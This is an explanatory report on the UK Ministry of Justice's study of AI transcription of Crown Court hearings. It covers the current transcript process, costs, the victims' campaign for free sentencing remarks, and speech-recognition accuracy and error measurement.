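# The UK Ministry of Justice's study of AI court transcripts

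## How a Crown Court hearing becomes a transcript

On 14 April 2026 the UK government announced a study of whether AI can accurately transcribe court hearings. HM Courts & Tribunals Service (HMCTS), which runs the courts of England and Wales, leads the study. According to the Ministry of Justice's *AI court transcripts to boost access to justice for victims*, HMCTS will explore whether the ministry's in-house AI tool, Justice Transcribe, could produce transcripts that meet the required standard of accuracy more quickly and cheaply than the present method.

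The Crown Court tries serious criminal cases in England and Wales, usually with a jury. Stenographers once took down what people said there, but the courts phased them out in favour of audio recording, and the last stenographer's contract at the Old Bailey ended in March 2012. Each recording now goes into an archive, and typists at a private company transcribe some or all of it only if someone requests and pays for a transcript.

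### The recording

Rule 5.5 of *The Criminal Procedure Rules 2020* (2020) required court staff to arrange a recording of any Crown Court proceedings that could lead to an appeal to the Court of Appeal, unless the judge directed otherwise. Staff also had to arrange a transcript for anyone who wanted one, with some exceptions for private hearings and protected information. New rules replaced the 2020 rules in 2025.

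DARTS (Digital Audio Recording Transcription) makes and stores the recordings, but people at outside companies transcribe them. According to HMCTS's *The DARTS challenge* (2026), engineers finished moving the archive, nearly 600 terabytes of audio, to the cloud in May 2025. Rebuilding the database was harder than copying the files, even though the copying had to be repeated 98 million times. The database links each recording to a date, a place, related cases and the sentence, and staff need it to find a recording and work out when to delete it. Transcription companies now get audio within minutes of a request instead of hours, so an AI tool could save little time at this step.

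How long a recording lasts depends on how the case ended. The old policy was to destroy Crown Court recordings after seven years. The ministry has since told the journalist and academic Brian Thornton, whose findings appear in The Justice Gap's *Open Justice*, that staff have applied new periods since 9 October 2023:

- one year after a not-guilty verdict
- seven years after a sentence other than prison
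- seven years or the length of the sentence, whichever is longer, after a prison sentence
- 99 years after a life sentence

Campaigners against miscarriages of justice welcomed this, and it is a large improvement for a prisoner serving twenty years. For acquittals, however, the period falls from seven years to one. Sarah Sackman, the courts minister, confirmed the one-year minimum in a written answer in July 2025, which Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, carries as *Law Reporting* (2025). Complainants who want to understand why a jury acquitted therefore have the least time to request a transcript.

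Magistrates' courts, which handle less serious offences, have had no such archive. Their hearings "are never recorded", according to the government's page *Apply for a transcript of a court or tribunal hearing*, but the government plans to start recording them.

### Who asks, and how

Transcripts have several uses. Lawyers need them for appeals, and DARTS recordings are also used for parole hearings. The Ministry of Justice's *Framework for Court Reporting & Transcription (CRT) Services* also lists legal publishing and case law. Robbie Moore, the Conservative MP who opened a Commons debate on transcripts in March 2026, spoke of journalists who can no longer sit through trials in person, and of victims. A victim who gives evidence takes part in only some of the trial. One woman whose case Moore described said she left the system "mystified as to what happened", according to Parallel Parliament's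 *Court and Tribunal Transcripts Debate* (2026).

Almost anyone may apply for a transcript. The application form, EX107, is HMCTS's *Request for transcription of Court or Tribunal proceedings* (2025), and it includes a box for people with no involvement in the case. Applicants give the court, the case number, the judge, the date and the approximate start and end times. They also give a reason, choose a delivery speed and tick the part of the hearing they want. The most common choices for a victim are the sentencing remarks, in which the judge explains the sentence, and perhaps the summing-up, in which the judge takes the jury through the law and the evidence. Other options include the prosecution's opening, one witness's evidence, the legal arguments or the whole hearing.

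eScribers, one of the contracted companies, states on its customer page, *Crown Courts*, that it transcribes each "court event" whole, so someone who wants five minutes of a long cross-examination has to buy all of it.

The form goes first to the court, where staff have two working days to process it. They check whether a transcript already exists, whether reporting restrictions apply and whether a judge must approve the text before release. They also record whether the applicant has permission to order a transcript, but official documents differ on when permission is needed. Under the 2020 rules, a transcriber had to supply a public hearing's transcript to any person who paid, unless this broke a reporting restriction. HMCTS's *Guidance for requesting a transcript* mentions a judge's permission only for hearings held in private. But a table in the 2023 contract between the Ministry of Justice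 and its suppliers marks Crown Court requests in general as needing judicial permission. eScribers tells its customers that the need for permission depends on the nature of the case and their connection to it. Applicants therefore can't be sure beforehand whether they need permission, and the court can refuse part or all of a transcript.

Once the court has dealt with the form, the form goes to the company contracted to cover that court. The Ministry of Justice (2023) appointed eight companies to a framework agreement worth £22.1 million, from June 2023 to June 2027. Five of them cover the Crown Court, each with its own list of courts. Acolad has the Old Bailey, Epiq has Birmingham, Marten Walsh Cherer has Manchester, The Transcription Agency has Cardiff and eScribers has Oxford. Applicants in civil cases may pick any of the five, but Crown Court applicants have no choice. Moore called this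 a monopoly.

The company then sends an estimate based on the length of the hearing. At eScribers, a customer without an account pays the whole estimate before transcription starts. Appeals can skip much of this process because the Court of Appeal's case system can send orders to suppliers automatically.

### Typing, redaction and approval

The transcriber downloads the audio from DARTS. Under the contract, the data may not leave the UK, and the supplier's equipment must preserve the separate channels of a multi-channel recording. The transcriber must know legal terms, look up the cases that lawyers cite, and get names and places right. They may ask the court for the case papers to check these details. One transcription company told The Justice Gap that typing takes about five times as long as the speech.

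The text must be verbatim, except that when a judge giving a ruling or judgment breaks off a sentence and starts again, the transcriber leaves out the false start. An AI transcript that included every word of a ruling would therefore depart from the contract's format, and anyone who scores AI output against existing transcripts has to allow for that.

If a recording is too poor to transcribe, the supplier must tell the court and the customer, log the fault and refund any payment. The supplier checks a sample of its own transcripts for quality and certifies at the end of each one that the text is "an accurate and complete record of the proceedings".

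Redaction means removing details that must not be released, such as those that identify a protected person. Complainants in sexual offence cases have lifelong anonymity by law, and judges can make orders protecting children and others. The supplier's staff do the redaction, checking for restrictions in a fixed order. They first consider whether the case is of a kind where restrictions apply automatically. If not, they look for a restriction on the form or in DARTS. If they find none, they listen for any sign of one in the recording, since a judge may have announced an order in court that nobody entered in the system. If in doubt, they must ask the court. They then anonymise the text as needed and print the restrictions prominently on the transcript. Redaction requires knowledge of the case as well as of the words, which helps explain why it later became a point of dispute in Parliament.

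Only Epiq transcribes hearings held in private, and it does so at a secure unit. Under the 2020 rules, normally only people who had been at the hearing and the official who handles criminal appeals could have a copy.

Some transcripts then go to the judge for approval. On the form, court staff can mark the whole order, only the judgment, or nothing for approval. The supplier sends a draft, the judge's clerk returns it with corrections, and they repeat this until the judge is satisfied. The supplier then has one working day to send the final version to the customer, normally as a PDF by email.

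Suppliers' delivery times don't include the time a judge takes to approve the transcript. Moore told the Commons that approval alone can add weeks or even months, and eScribers warns customers that it can only chase the court from time to time.

The wait for a transcript matters most to victims who think a sentence is too low, because they have only 28 days to ask the Attorney General to challenge it. The slowest and cheapest service takes two working days at the court and twelve at the supplier, or 18 to 20 calendar days in total. That leaves eight to ten days for payment, the judge's part in the process and reading the transcript. Some victims and bereaved families can instead apply for free sentencing remarks, but the court can take 20 working days to respond, which is the full 28 calendar days.

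AI could shorten the supplier's part of this process, but so can paying more for the overnight service that suppliers already offer, subject to availability. Even an AI tool that transcribed a hearing in minutes would not shorten the judge's queue.

### What it costs

Suppliers charge by the folio, a block of 72 words, and charge more for faster delivery. HMCTS publishes maximum folio prices for civil, family and tribunal hearings but not for the Crown Court, where the supplier quotes a price on request. In the Law Gazette in March 2026, Natalie Byrom, a former adviser to HMCTS on open data, criticised this as less transparent. eScribers, however, publishes its Crown Court rates and assumes two and a half folios, or 180 words, for each minute of audio.

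That is enough to work out an example. An hour of sentencing remarks comes to 150 folios, or 10,800 words. For a whole trial, suppose that the court sits for ten days and records five hours a day. That makes 50 hours, 7,500 folios and 540,000 words. Before VAT, the prices are:

| Delivery | Rate per folio | One hour of sentencing remarks | Ten-day trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 working days | £1.09 | £163.50 | £8,175 |
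| 7 working days | £1.26 | £189.00 | £9,450 |
| 3 working days | £1.36 | £204.00 | £10,200 |
| 48 hours | £1.41 | £211.50 | £10,575 |
| Overnight | £1.51 | £226.50 | £11,325 |

The cheapest trial transcript costs £9,810 including 20% VAT. The price depends more on length than on delivery speed. Overnight delivery costs about 39% more than the slowest service, but the difference in price between transcribing an hour and transcribing a trial is much larger.

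These estimates are fairly close to the costs people report. Moore cited a woman who was told that transcripts of a seven-week trial would cost more than £30,000. On the same assumptions, seven weeks at the cheapest rate would cost about £28,600, or £34,300 with VAT.

Sentencing remarks usually take less than an hour, though. Sackman told Parliament in June 2025 that a transcript of them typically costs £45 to £50 (Parallel Parliament), which covers about a quarter of an hour of speech at eScribers' cheapest rate. Short orders like these pull the averages down. In 2024 suppliers produced 45,178 court and tribunal transcripts at an average of £117 per order before VAT, according to another of Sackman's answers (Parallel Parliament, *Law Reporting*, 2025). The average for the Crown Court alone was £96.11 in the year to August 2023, according to the ministry (Parallel Parliament, *HM Courts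 and Tribunals Service*, 2023). Sackman conceded that the average is a poor guide to the range, since a transcript of a full trial can cost £25,000 or more.

The company that gave The Justice Gap its estimate of typing time said it charges about £150 per court hour plus VAT. If a court hour takes five hours to type, the company earns £30 per hour of typing, which also has to cover checking, redaction, administration and any profit. That isn't obviously excessive for skilled work. It does suggest that typing makes up much of the cost, and that a good enough machine could therefore lower the price considerably, though how far would depend on how much checking its text needed. The government's reply to a petition, in UK Parliament's *Make all court and tribunal transcripts available free of charge*, attributes the expense of full transcripts to their length and to the quality assurance that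 keeps them accurate and protects personal data.

Byrom instead blames the way HMCTS buys the service. HMCTS pays for the transcripts it needs, while members of the public pay the companies directly at commercial rates. As a result, the first customer pays nearly the whole cost of a transcript, and eScribers sells further copies at 10p a page. Lack of choice may also matter, because a Crown Court customer has to take the local company's price. Customers in civil cases can shop around, and the maximum price for the slowest service ranges from 83p a folio at Acolad to £1.50 at The Transcription Agency.

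### The accuracy standard

In April 2025 an MP asked what level of accuracy the ministry would require of AI transcripts of trials. Sackman replied on 2 May that the contract requires suppliers of Crown Court transcripts to be 99.5% accurate, and that the ministry was aiming at a "similar level" for AI (Parallel Parliament, *Law Reporting*, 2025).

If the figure refers to words, it allows one error in every 200, or 54 in an hour of sentencing remarks and 2,700 in the ten-day trial. Sackman did not explain what counts as an error, or whether a wrong "the" counts as much as a missing "not". "Similar" also does not mean "equal". In the March 2026 debate, another justice minister, Jake Richards, set a higher standard than the ministry's own contract does, telling MPs that it is "paramount that court transcripts are perfect".

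The 99.5% accuracy figure is a requirement, and Sackman gave no measurement of how accurate human transcribers are. Suppliers check their own transcripts, sampling a proportion agreed with the ministry. If human transcribers fall below 99.5%, an AI tool could miss the requirement and still be at least as accurate as they are.

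## The campaign for free transcripts up to January 2026

The price of transcripts became a political issue through the cases of a few victims, especially Juliana Terlizzi. In 2020 her then boyfriend drugged and raped her, and in 2022 Isleworth Crown Court jailed him for more than 13 years. Terlizzi, who has waived her anonymity, had stayed away from the trial, and her therapist recommended that she read the transcript. The court told her that a transcript of the ten days would cost £7,459.20, according to Byline Times' *Rishi Sunak Accused of Lying Over Cost of Justice* (2024).

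Terlizzi took the quote to her MP, the Liberal Democrat Sarah Olney. Olney later told the Commons that she had assumed from television dramas that victims always attend the trial, when people often discourage them from doing so (Parallel Parliament). In November 2023 she put down a motion calling for free transcripts for all victims and urging the Ministry of Justice to look at AI and captioning software as ways to cut the cost (UK Parliament, 2023). This was more than two years before the ministry announced its study.

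In April 2024 Olney raised the matter with the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, who replied that the government already offered "a free service to families of homicide victims". David Challen accused him of lying. Challen's mother, Sally, had killed his father in 2010 after years of abuse, and in 2019 she won her appeal against her murder conviction. When Challen sought a transcript of that appeal, he was quoted over £1,200. A judge refused to pay for it from public funds, and the court then refused to spare an official to sit with Challen while he listened to the recording. The free service Sunak described covered the judge's sentencing remarks, not an appeal hearing.

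### Open Justice For All

The founder of the main campaign, Open Justice For All, appears under two surnames. The Ministry of Justice called her Charlotte Schreurs in April 2026, while Hansard, the official record of Parliament, refers to a campaigner called Charlotte Meijer. They are almost certainly the same person. Schreurs wrote in an article for the marketing website Creativebrief that to watch the rest of her own trial she would have had to share a bench with the man's family and friends. The founder of Open Justice For All describes the same bench in *Charlotte Meiger*, a 2026 podcast from Justice Is Now. Neither account mentions the other surname. The podcast's transcript, which looks machine-made, also gives her surname as "Mayo".

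A magistrates' court acquitted the man she had accused of coercive control. When she asked for a transcript, the first person she spoke to warned her it would cost £20,000. Several emails later, she learned that nobody had recorded the trial and that the court had already destroyed its notes. She set out to get magistrates' hearings recorded and to make transcripts free for all victims. She worked with Claire Waxman, then London's Victims' Commissioner and now the Victims' Commissioner for England and Wales.

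Nobody knows how many victims have faced large bills. Schreurs wrote that victims routinely receive quotes of £6,000 to £22,000 for a trial. Waxman told BBC News of one quote of £30,000, and of quotes between £30 and £300 for sentencing remarks alone (*Empower victims with court transcripts*). In January 2026 the courts minister, Sarah Sackman, said that the ministry holds no data on what victims have paid for sentencing remarks or on how many gave up because of the cost (Parallel Parliament). The campaign's figures are quotes, not payments, but they are plausible, since Terlizzi's is a little below what eScribers' published rates imply for a ten-day trial.

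The thousands of pounds that campaigners cited was the price of a whole trial transcript, while the £40 or £50 that ministers cited covered only the sentencing remarks. The government met part of the demand by making transcripts of sentencing remarks free, in stages.

### The first concessions

Bereaved families were the first group to be offered free transcripts, and they could already ask for free sentencing remarks when Sunak spoke in April 2024. In a July 2025 answer on Parallel Parliament, Sackman described a scheme for families of victims of murder, manslaughter and fatal road offences. Byline Times saw no mention of it on the government's information page or on the application forms. Baroness Hamwee told the Lords in February 2026 that some courts were also asking bereaved families to complete a form about their finances. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill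 Debate*, she was appalled that applicants had to give their rent, assets and 14 categories of spending.

The ministry next opened a one-year pilot for victims of rape and other sexual offences on 28 May 2024, Today's Family Lawyer reported. It covered only Crown Court sentencing remarks, so victims could use it only if there was a conviction. In February, after the government turned down her amendment for free transcripts, Olney had called this plan "not good enough" in a speech on Parallel Parliament's *Sarah Olney* (2024). She compared it with a pilot about to begin in Scotland, where complainants in High Court cases of rape or sexual assault can have free transcripts whatever the verdict, according to the Scottish Government.

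HMCTS received 498 applications between May 2024 and 25 April 2025, a minister said in Parallel Parliament's *Sexual Offences* (2025). That is about 45 a month across England and Wales. The figure probably understates demand. The pilot began during a general election campaign, when government departments restrict publicity, and the founder of Open Justice For All says she heard of it only six months later. The ministry has since given the Witness Service, which supports people at court, an information sheet to hand out. It has also set up a web page, briefed more than 70 organisations and posted on social media, according to Parallel Parliament's *Sexual Offences* (2026).

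One woman who used the pilot, whom the BBC calls Sarah, received ten pages in which the judge described her as brave. She rereads them when she feels overwhelmed. She said she would never have applied if there had been a fee, which suggests past sales are a poor guide to how many people will want a free transcript.

The ministry has said less about cost. In March 2025 Sackman said that officials were assessing the pilot's value to victims, its effect on judges and its cost (Parallel Parliament's *Sexual Offences*, 2025). On 19 January 2026 *Free access to sentencing remarks for all victims*, a ministry press release, called the pilot a success that had supported victims' wellbeing and increased their faith in the justice system. Two days later Lord Timpson, the prisons minister, told the Lords that the assessment was still under way and that the results would appear "shortly" (Parallel Parliament's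 *Sentencing Bill Debate*). No evaluation or cost figure has come to light since. At the ministry's typical price of £45 to £50, 498 sets of remarks would cost £22,000 to £25,000, plus the time of judges and court staff.

The government continued the scheme without waiting for the assessment. The Independent Sentencing Review, led by the former justice secretary David Gauke, recommended continuing it, and on 22 May 2025 the justice secretary, Shabana Mahmood, agreed. The permanent scheme started on 30 May, according to Sarah Champion MP, who had pressed ministers for it in written questions. Mahmood also told MPs that AI was nearly accurate enough to produce a court record, "but we are not quite there yet".

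### From a Lords defeat to the Sentencing Act

In 2017 David Lammy, then a backbench MP, recommended publishing all sentencing remarks in audio and in writing, as the Law Gazette recalled. The Commons Justice Committee recommended the same for the Crown Court in 2022. It also wanted the Victims' Code to give Crown Court victims a right to a free transcript, but the government of the day replied that a transcript would not be appropriate in every case. In September 2025 Baroness Newlove, then Victims' Commissioner, protested to Lammy, who by then ran the Ministry of Justice. In her *Letter to the Deputy Prime Minister* (2025), she asked when a transcript could ever be inappropriate, given that judges make sentencing remarks in open court.

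The extension to all victims came after a government defeat. On 1 December 2025 Lord Keen of Elie, a Conservative, proposed an amendment to the Sentencing Bill that would require all Crown Court sentencing remarks to be published online for free within two sitting days. Timpson objected that this would be "a significant financial burden" and that a judge has to oversee the release of any transcript. He added that the government was exploring whether AI could lower the cost, according to Parallel Parliament's *Sentencing Bill Debate* (2025). Keen withdrew the amendment and later proposed one that covered only remarks someone had requested. The Lords passed it on 6 January 2026 by 204 votes to 136, according to Church in Parliament's *Votes* (2026), and it became Lords Amendment 7.

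On 19 January Lammy announced that all victims in Crown Court cases would get free transcripts of sentencing remarks. The next day the government asked the Commons to reject Amendment 7 and accept its own clause instead. The justice minister Jake Richards argued that a legal duty on judges to approve "all Crown court transcripts" could add significantly to their work and slow efforts to reduce the case backlog. Kieran Mullan, for the Conservatives, pointed out that the amendment covered only remarks that someone had asked for. Parallel Parliament (2026) has both speeches.

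Richards's objection was weaker than it sounded. Official guidance already required a judge's approval, as Newlove had complained in her letter, so Amendment 7 would mostly have written existing practice into law. Extra work would come from extra requests, and the government's clause invites those too. A better argument was that Amendment 7 let anyone ask, including journalists and researchers, and so might have brought in many more requests. The two texts, both in UK Parliament's *Sentencing Bill*, differ in other ways as well:

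| | Lords Amendment 7 | The government's clause |
|---|---|---|
| Who can ask | Anyone | Victims, as defined in later regulations |
| Who must provide the remarks | The court | The Secretary of State |
| Deadline | 14 days after the request | Left to regulations; ministers intend 14 days |
| Judge's approval | Compulsory | Left to regulations or court rules |
| Publication online | Allowed | No provision |

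The Commons rejected Amendment 7 by 319 votes to 127, according to the MP Valerie Vaz (2026). The Lords accepted the substitute on 21 January, and the Bill became law on 22 January, as the Prison Reform Trust's *Sentencing Act receives Royal Assent* (2026) reported. The new right is in section 22 of the *Sentencing Act 2026* (2026).

Much of it still depends on regulations, which ministers can make only after consulting the Lord Chief Justice and winning a vote in each House. The regulations will set out who counts as a victim, what exceptions apply and what a transcript may omit. Timpson promised a broad definition of a victim and few exceptions, such as protecting another victim's identity. If transcripts had to be supplied within 14 days, a victim who asked for one immediately after sentencing would have 14 of the 28 days allowed for challenging the sentence left.

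Victims will be able to use the new right from spring 2027. Until then, victims of crimes such as burglary still have to pay. In 2026, the founder of Open Justice For All spoke of the right as if it were already in operation.

### What the right leaves out

Neither Terlizzi nor Schreurs would get what she originally asked for. Terlizzi wanted a transcript of the whole trial, but the right does not cover the evidence, the lawyers' speeches or the summing-up. Olney nevertheless called the right "a huge step forward". Schreurs would get nothing, because her case was heard in a magistrates' court and ended in an acquittal.

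In January 2026, Sackman said an extension to acquittals was "not possible", since without a sentence there are no sentencing remarks to transcribe. But in a jury trial the judge sums up before the verdict, even if the defendant is then acquitted, and Waxman has asked for a transcript of that summing-up. It would give a complainant the judge's account of the evidence, though not the jury's reasons, which juries don't give.

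Baroness Levitt, another justice minister, defended the choice of sentencing remarks on different grounds in February 2026. She told the Lords that judges always structure them in the same way, giving the facts, then the plea or conviction, then the reasons for the sentence and the guidelines behind it. She said that summings-up are very different and that free transcripts of more kinds of hearing could create significant operational burdens for the courts. The founder of Open Justice For All says that officials gave her a similar answer, citing mainly judges' workload but also money. Scotland's pilot shows that a government can provide transcripts after acquittals, at least for a limited group of cases.

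Transcripts are harder to provide in magistrates' courts because a transcript requires a recording. Sackman said that the ministry was not considering free transcripts there but would keep the question under review as recording begins.

In July 2025 Sackman said that HMCTS had no technical means of sharing audio files, which might be a cheaper alternative to free transcripts because nobody would have to type them. The founder of Open Justice For All said that a victim may not wish to hear the perpetrator's voice again.

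### Why the price now matters to the ministry

When victims paid the transcription companies themselves, cheaper transcripts would mainly have saved victims money. If transcripts are free to victims, the ministry pays for them, and pays again for each new request. Providing sentencing remarks alone is affordable, since ten thousand sets at £45 to £50 each would cost £450,000 to £500,000. If AI halved that price, the ministry would save at most £250,000.

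At eScribers' cheapest rate, a thousand full transcripts of ten-day trials would cost about £8.2 million before VAT, more than a third of the value of the ministry's four-year framework agreement with its suppliers. Halving the price would save over £4 million. The financial case for AI is therefore much stronger for transcripts of whole trials, which the new right excludes, than for the transcripts it covers.

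In May 2026 Sackman said that the government had no plans to make other kinds of transcript free, but that the AI study would provide evidence for future decisions about expansion, according to Parallel Parliament's *Sexual Offences* (2026).

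## How speech recognition works and how its errors are counted

AI could save the most money on transcripts of whole trials, but trials are much harder to transcribe than sentencing remarks. A judge passing sentence is a single, practised speaker who talks near a microphone with few interruptions. In a trial, lawyers and witnesses talk over each other, some witnesses mumble, and others give evidence through an interpreter. Speech recognition (software that turns recorded speech into text) could therefore be good enough for sentencing remarks but not for cross-examination.

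### From microphone to text

Software can't transcribe words that the microphones didn't pick up, and a distant microphone picks up more of the room's echo. If a court records each microphone on its own channel, the software can use the channels to tell speakers apart. The ministry's contract requires suppliers to preserve these channels. Filtering out noise before transcription can increase errors. *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026) describes a test on audio from a body-worn camera in which a neural noise filter consistently increased transcription errors, so the developers only evened out the volume.

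The software then cuts the recording into pieces. Whisper, an open-source recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022 and that many other systems build on, processes up to 30 seconds at a time. Often a separate program first detects speech and removes the silences, but it may also remove a quiet answer.

A speech recogniser can make many more errors when it receives audio in short pieces than when it receives the whole recording. *Mind the Accent Gap* (Haq, Rudovic and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-ASR, a recogniser from the Chinese company Alibaba, on British speakers. Its error rate for Scottish speakers was 11.4% with whole recordings and 22.2% when it received the audio one second at a time, roughly as in live captioning. For speakers from southern England, the rate rose only from 11.8% to 12.9%. Crown Court transcripts are made from finished recordings, so an AI tool for the courts could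 avoid this problem.

The next step is recognition, which older systems split into three parts: one matched the audio to speech sounds, another matched the sounds to written characters, and a third estimated which words were likely to follow each other. In modern systems, a single neural network trained on years' worth of audio with matching transcripts does all of this. Its encoder turns the sound into numbers, and its decoder uses those numbers to predict the text piece by piece. In the most accurate designs, each prediction also depends on the text so far. Some decoders are large language models that had already been trained on huge amounts of writing.

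This knowledge of language helps the software choose between words that sound the same, such as "brakes" and "breaks". It also makes the software more likely to write what people usually say. In an example from Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, a speaker broke off twice, saying "I don't know- pop culture is-", and the software wrote "I don't know what pop culture is". A similar error could make a witness who hesitates or changes course appear to have given a complete and confident answer.

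The software also makes more errors on names and legal terms, because they are rare in its training data. Developers can give it a list of words that are likely to come up. *CourtNav* (2026), a system for finding passages in court documents by voice, uses a list of statutes, party names and common legal terms. The Crown Court could draw up such a list for each case from the papers that human transcribers request to check names.

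Speech recognition produces words without identifying who spoke them. Speaker attribution is usually a separate step, in which software groups stretches of audio by voice and then matches the times of each voice to the times of the words. It can go wrong when people talk over each other, when an answer is only one word long, or when the recogniser gets the timing wrong, as Harrington and colleagues' recogniser sometimes did. In a cross-examination, a barrister's accusation could be attributed to the witness and read as an admission.

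The software also predicts punctuation. Harrington's written evidence to the House of Lords Public Service Committee, *The use of transcripts in the criminal courts*, quotes a speaker who said "He does a cooki- he does cooking now". The software wrote "He does a cookie. He is cooking now.", and the full stop makes the error look deliberate.

As a last step, some systems use a large language model to tidy up the text. If that model receives only the text, it cannot check what the speaker said. It may correct an obvious slip, but it may also turn nonsense into a sensible sentence that nobody spoke. A reader who sees nonsense knows to go back to the recording, so tidying can make a transcript harder to check even though it reads better.

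Interpreters make several of these steps harder. Two languages alternate in the same recording, and an interpreter may whisper to a defendant while someone else is speaking. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) found that Whisper sometimes wrote in other languages even when set to English. It correctly transcribed one speaker's Ukrainian, but in another case it produced Chinese that nobody had spoken, ending with the words for "thanks for watching". The recordings they tested were interviews without interpreters, so it is unknown how often this would happen in court.

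Speech recognition takes very little computer time. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) ranks recognisers on a public set of tests. The most accurate one in March 2026 worked 525 times faster than people speak, transcribing an hour of speech in about seven seconds. Any significant delay or cost would come from having people check the transcript.

### Counting the errors

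The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate, or WER. Someone compares the software's text with a reference transcript made by people and counts the differences:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the software replaced (substitutions), D the number it left out (deletions), I the number it added (insertions), and N the number of words in the reference transcript. In the body-worn camera test, there were 84 substitutions, 46 deletions and 27 insertions in a 484-word passage. That makes 157 errors and a word error rate of 32.4%.

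If a witness says "The defendant did not enter the house" and the software drops "not", the transcript means the opposite of what the witness said. That is one deletion in seven words, a word error rate of 1/7, or about 14%. If the witness says "um" before "enter" and the software drops only the "um", that is also one error, though the meaning is unchanged. In a long transcript, either error adds the same amount to the word error rate.

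At 150 words a minute, an hour of speech has 9,000 words. (At eScribers' 180 words a minute, these numbers would be a fifth higher.)

| Word error rate | Errors in an hour | One error every |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 45 | 80 seconds |
| 1% | 90 | 40 seconds |
| 2% | 180 | 20 seconds |
| 5% | 450 | 8 seconds |

The top row is the standard in the ministry's contract for human transcribers, if its 99.5% refers to words.

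An average can also hide a very high error rate for one speaker. In Harrington's evidence, Whisper's error rate was 30% for a speaker with a "mumbly" voice. If the judge and lawyers spoke 8,000 words in an hour, with an error rate of 1%, and a witness like that spoke 1,000, the transcript would have 80 errors in the judge's and lawyers' words and 300 in the witness's. The overall rate would be 4.2%, which sounds tolerable, but the transcript of the witness's evidence would be close to useless.

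The error rate also depends on the scoring rules. Srivastav and colleagues remove punctuation, capital letters and fillers such as "um" before they count errors, because some recognisers are designed to leave these out. This makes comparisons between products fairer, but it also means that a misplaced full stop is not counted as an error. *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) points out that punctuation can affect how well people understand a text. The basic formula also does not check speaker attribution, so a transcript with every word right but two speakers swapped throughout would have an error rate of 0%.

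Some researchers therefore score the important words separately. *PROFASR-BENCH* (2025), a test of speech recognition in finance, medicine, law and technology, labels items such as legal concepts, documents and roles so that errors in them can be counted on their own. A court could do the same with names, dates, numbers and the word "not".

### Accuracy on British and legal speech

Speech recognisers have improved greatly since 2005, when the best systems had word error rates of 20–30%, according to Harrington and colleagues. On 25 November 2026 the leading systems in the public ranking averaged about 4.4%, and the top system had error rates of about 2% on speech read aloud and 5–12% on spontaneous speech. Long recordings are harder than short clips. In March 2026 the best average was 7.3% on long recordings and 5.4% on short clips. These counts can include differences that aren't real mistakes,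 such as "gonna" for "going to". Still, the top system's error rates on spontaneous speech were at least ten times the 0.5% that the ministry's contract allows.

Harrington and colleagues examined what kinds of errors occurred. They used recordings of 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester, who wore microphones around their necks in a quiet room. They ran five minutes of each man's conversation, with the other speaker removed, through CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper designed to capture speech word for word. These conditions are easier than a trial's, but errors still made up around 10% of the transcripts, 1,341 in total.

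Of those errors, 59% were substitutions, 37% deletions and 4% insertions. The original meaning was lost in 88.5% of the substitutions. That figure overstates the harm, because it includes changes that may not matter, such as "I don't know that" for "I didn't know that", and because about half the substitutions made no sense, so a reader would notice them. A more worrying 26.5% of substitutions made sense and sounded like the real words, but were wrong. For instance, "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that". By these percentages, there were about 210 such errors in 65 minutes of speech, or more than three a minute.

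The recogniser got "Leicester" right only 8 times out of 13, in recordings where many of the speakers lived there. It once skipped eleven seconds of speech, about 50 words. The researchers couldn't make out 69 passages. A careful typist would mark each of these "inaudible", but the recogniser wrote something for 57 of them and left out the other 12 without marking a gap.

This small study tested one recogniser, CrisperWhisper, on one kind of speaker, and the developers have since released a new version. But CrisperWhisper wasn't far behind the leader in the public ranking in March 2026, with an average error rate of 6.7% against 5.4%.

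For the effect of the room, the best evidence comes from Haq and colleagues, who work for the bank NatWest. They had 90 people with a range of accents read out questions about their spending, and tested 11 recogniser set-ups on the 2,919 usable recordings. They then added noise, echo and other voices to the same recordings, so that nothing else changed:

| Condition | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Clean recording | 6.0% |
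| Echo | 9.8% |
| Background noise | 11.8% |
| Telephone line | 12.9% |
| Other people talking | 20.0% |
| Several problems combined | 28.6% |

Other voices more than tripled the error rate. Accent mattered less in this test. In ten of the eleven set-ups, the best and worst of the four accent groups were no more than 3.3 percentage points apart. The exception was the recogniser that received its audio one second at a time. On this evidence, a court might improve its transcripts more by improving its microphones than by changing its recogniser. But the test used artificial noise and short questions about spending rather than courtroom noise and testimony.

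Haq and colleagues also found that the most important words were often missing or wrong. The name of a well-known shop was transcribed correctly only 56.3% of the time, and "60" days sometimes became "sixteen" or "six". A wrong number is especially hard to catch because the sentence still makes sense.

Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic about accents in *Connecting the Dots*. They ran 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, and for each set compared error rates for a standard accent and the accent with the most errors. The gap narrowed significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. In one of those two, the gap between southern British English and Irish English averaged 9 percentage points. It shrank over the whole period, but grew with each of the last few releases and was back to about that average for the newest system.

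Metzger and colleagues pick out the worst-served accent each time, which makes the gap look bigger than it is for most speakers. Courts also don't have to buy the newest recogniser. The last one in the series, from Meta, covers more than 1,600 languages, and a court that needed English would probably choose something else. Still, the results undermine the hope that accent gaps will close by themselves as recognisers improve. A ministry that updates its software would have to test it again on a range of accents, because an update can make some speakers' transcripts worse.

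*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), the best-known early study of the problem, compared recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. It matched the clips by length and by the speakers' age and gender. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, so the cause was how the software handled the sound of the speech rather than the choice of words. More than half the words were wrong in 23% of the clips of Black speakers, compared with 1.6% of the clips of white speakers. Today's error rates are much lower, but a defendant's or witness's words could still be transcribed less accurately than those of the lawyer questioning them.

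#### Speech in court

Legal speech seems to be harder to transcribe than speech on most other subjects. In *GigaSpeechBench* (2026), Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate of 11.3% on English legal speech, the third highest of twelve subjects and twice its rate for medicine.

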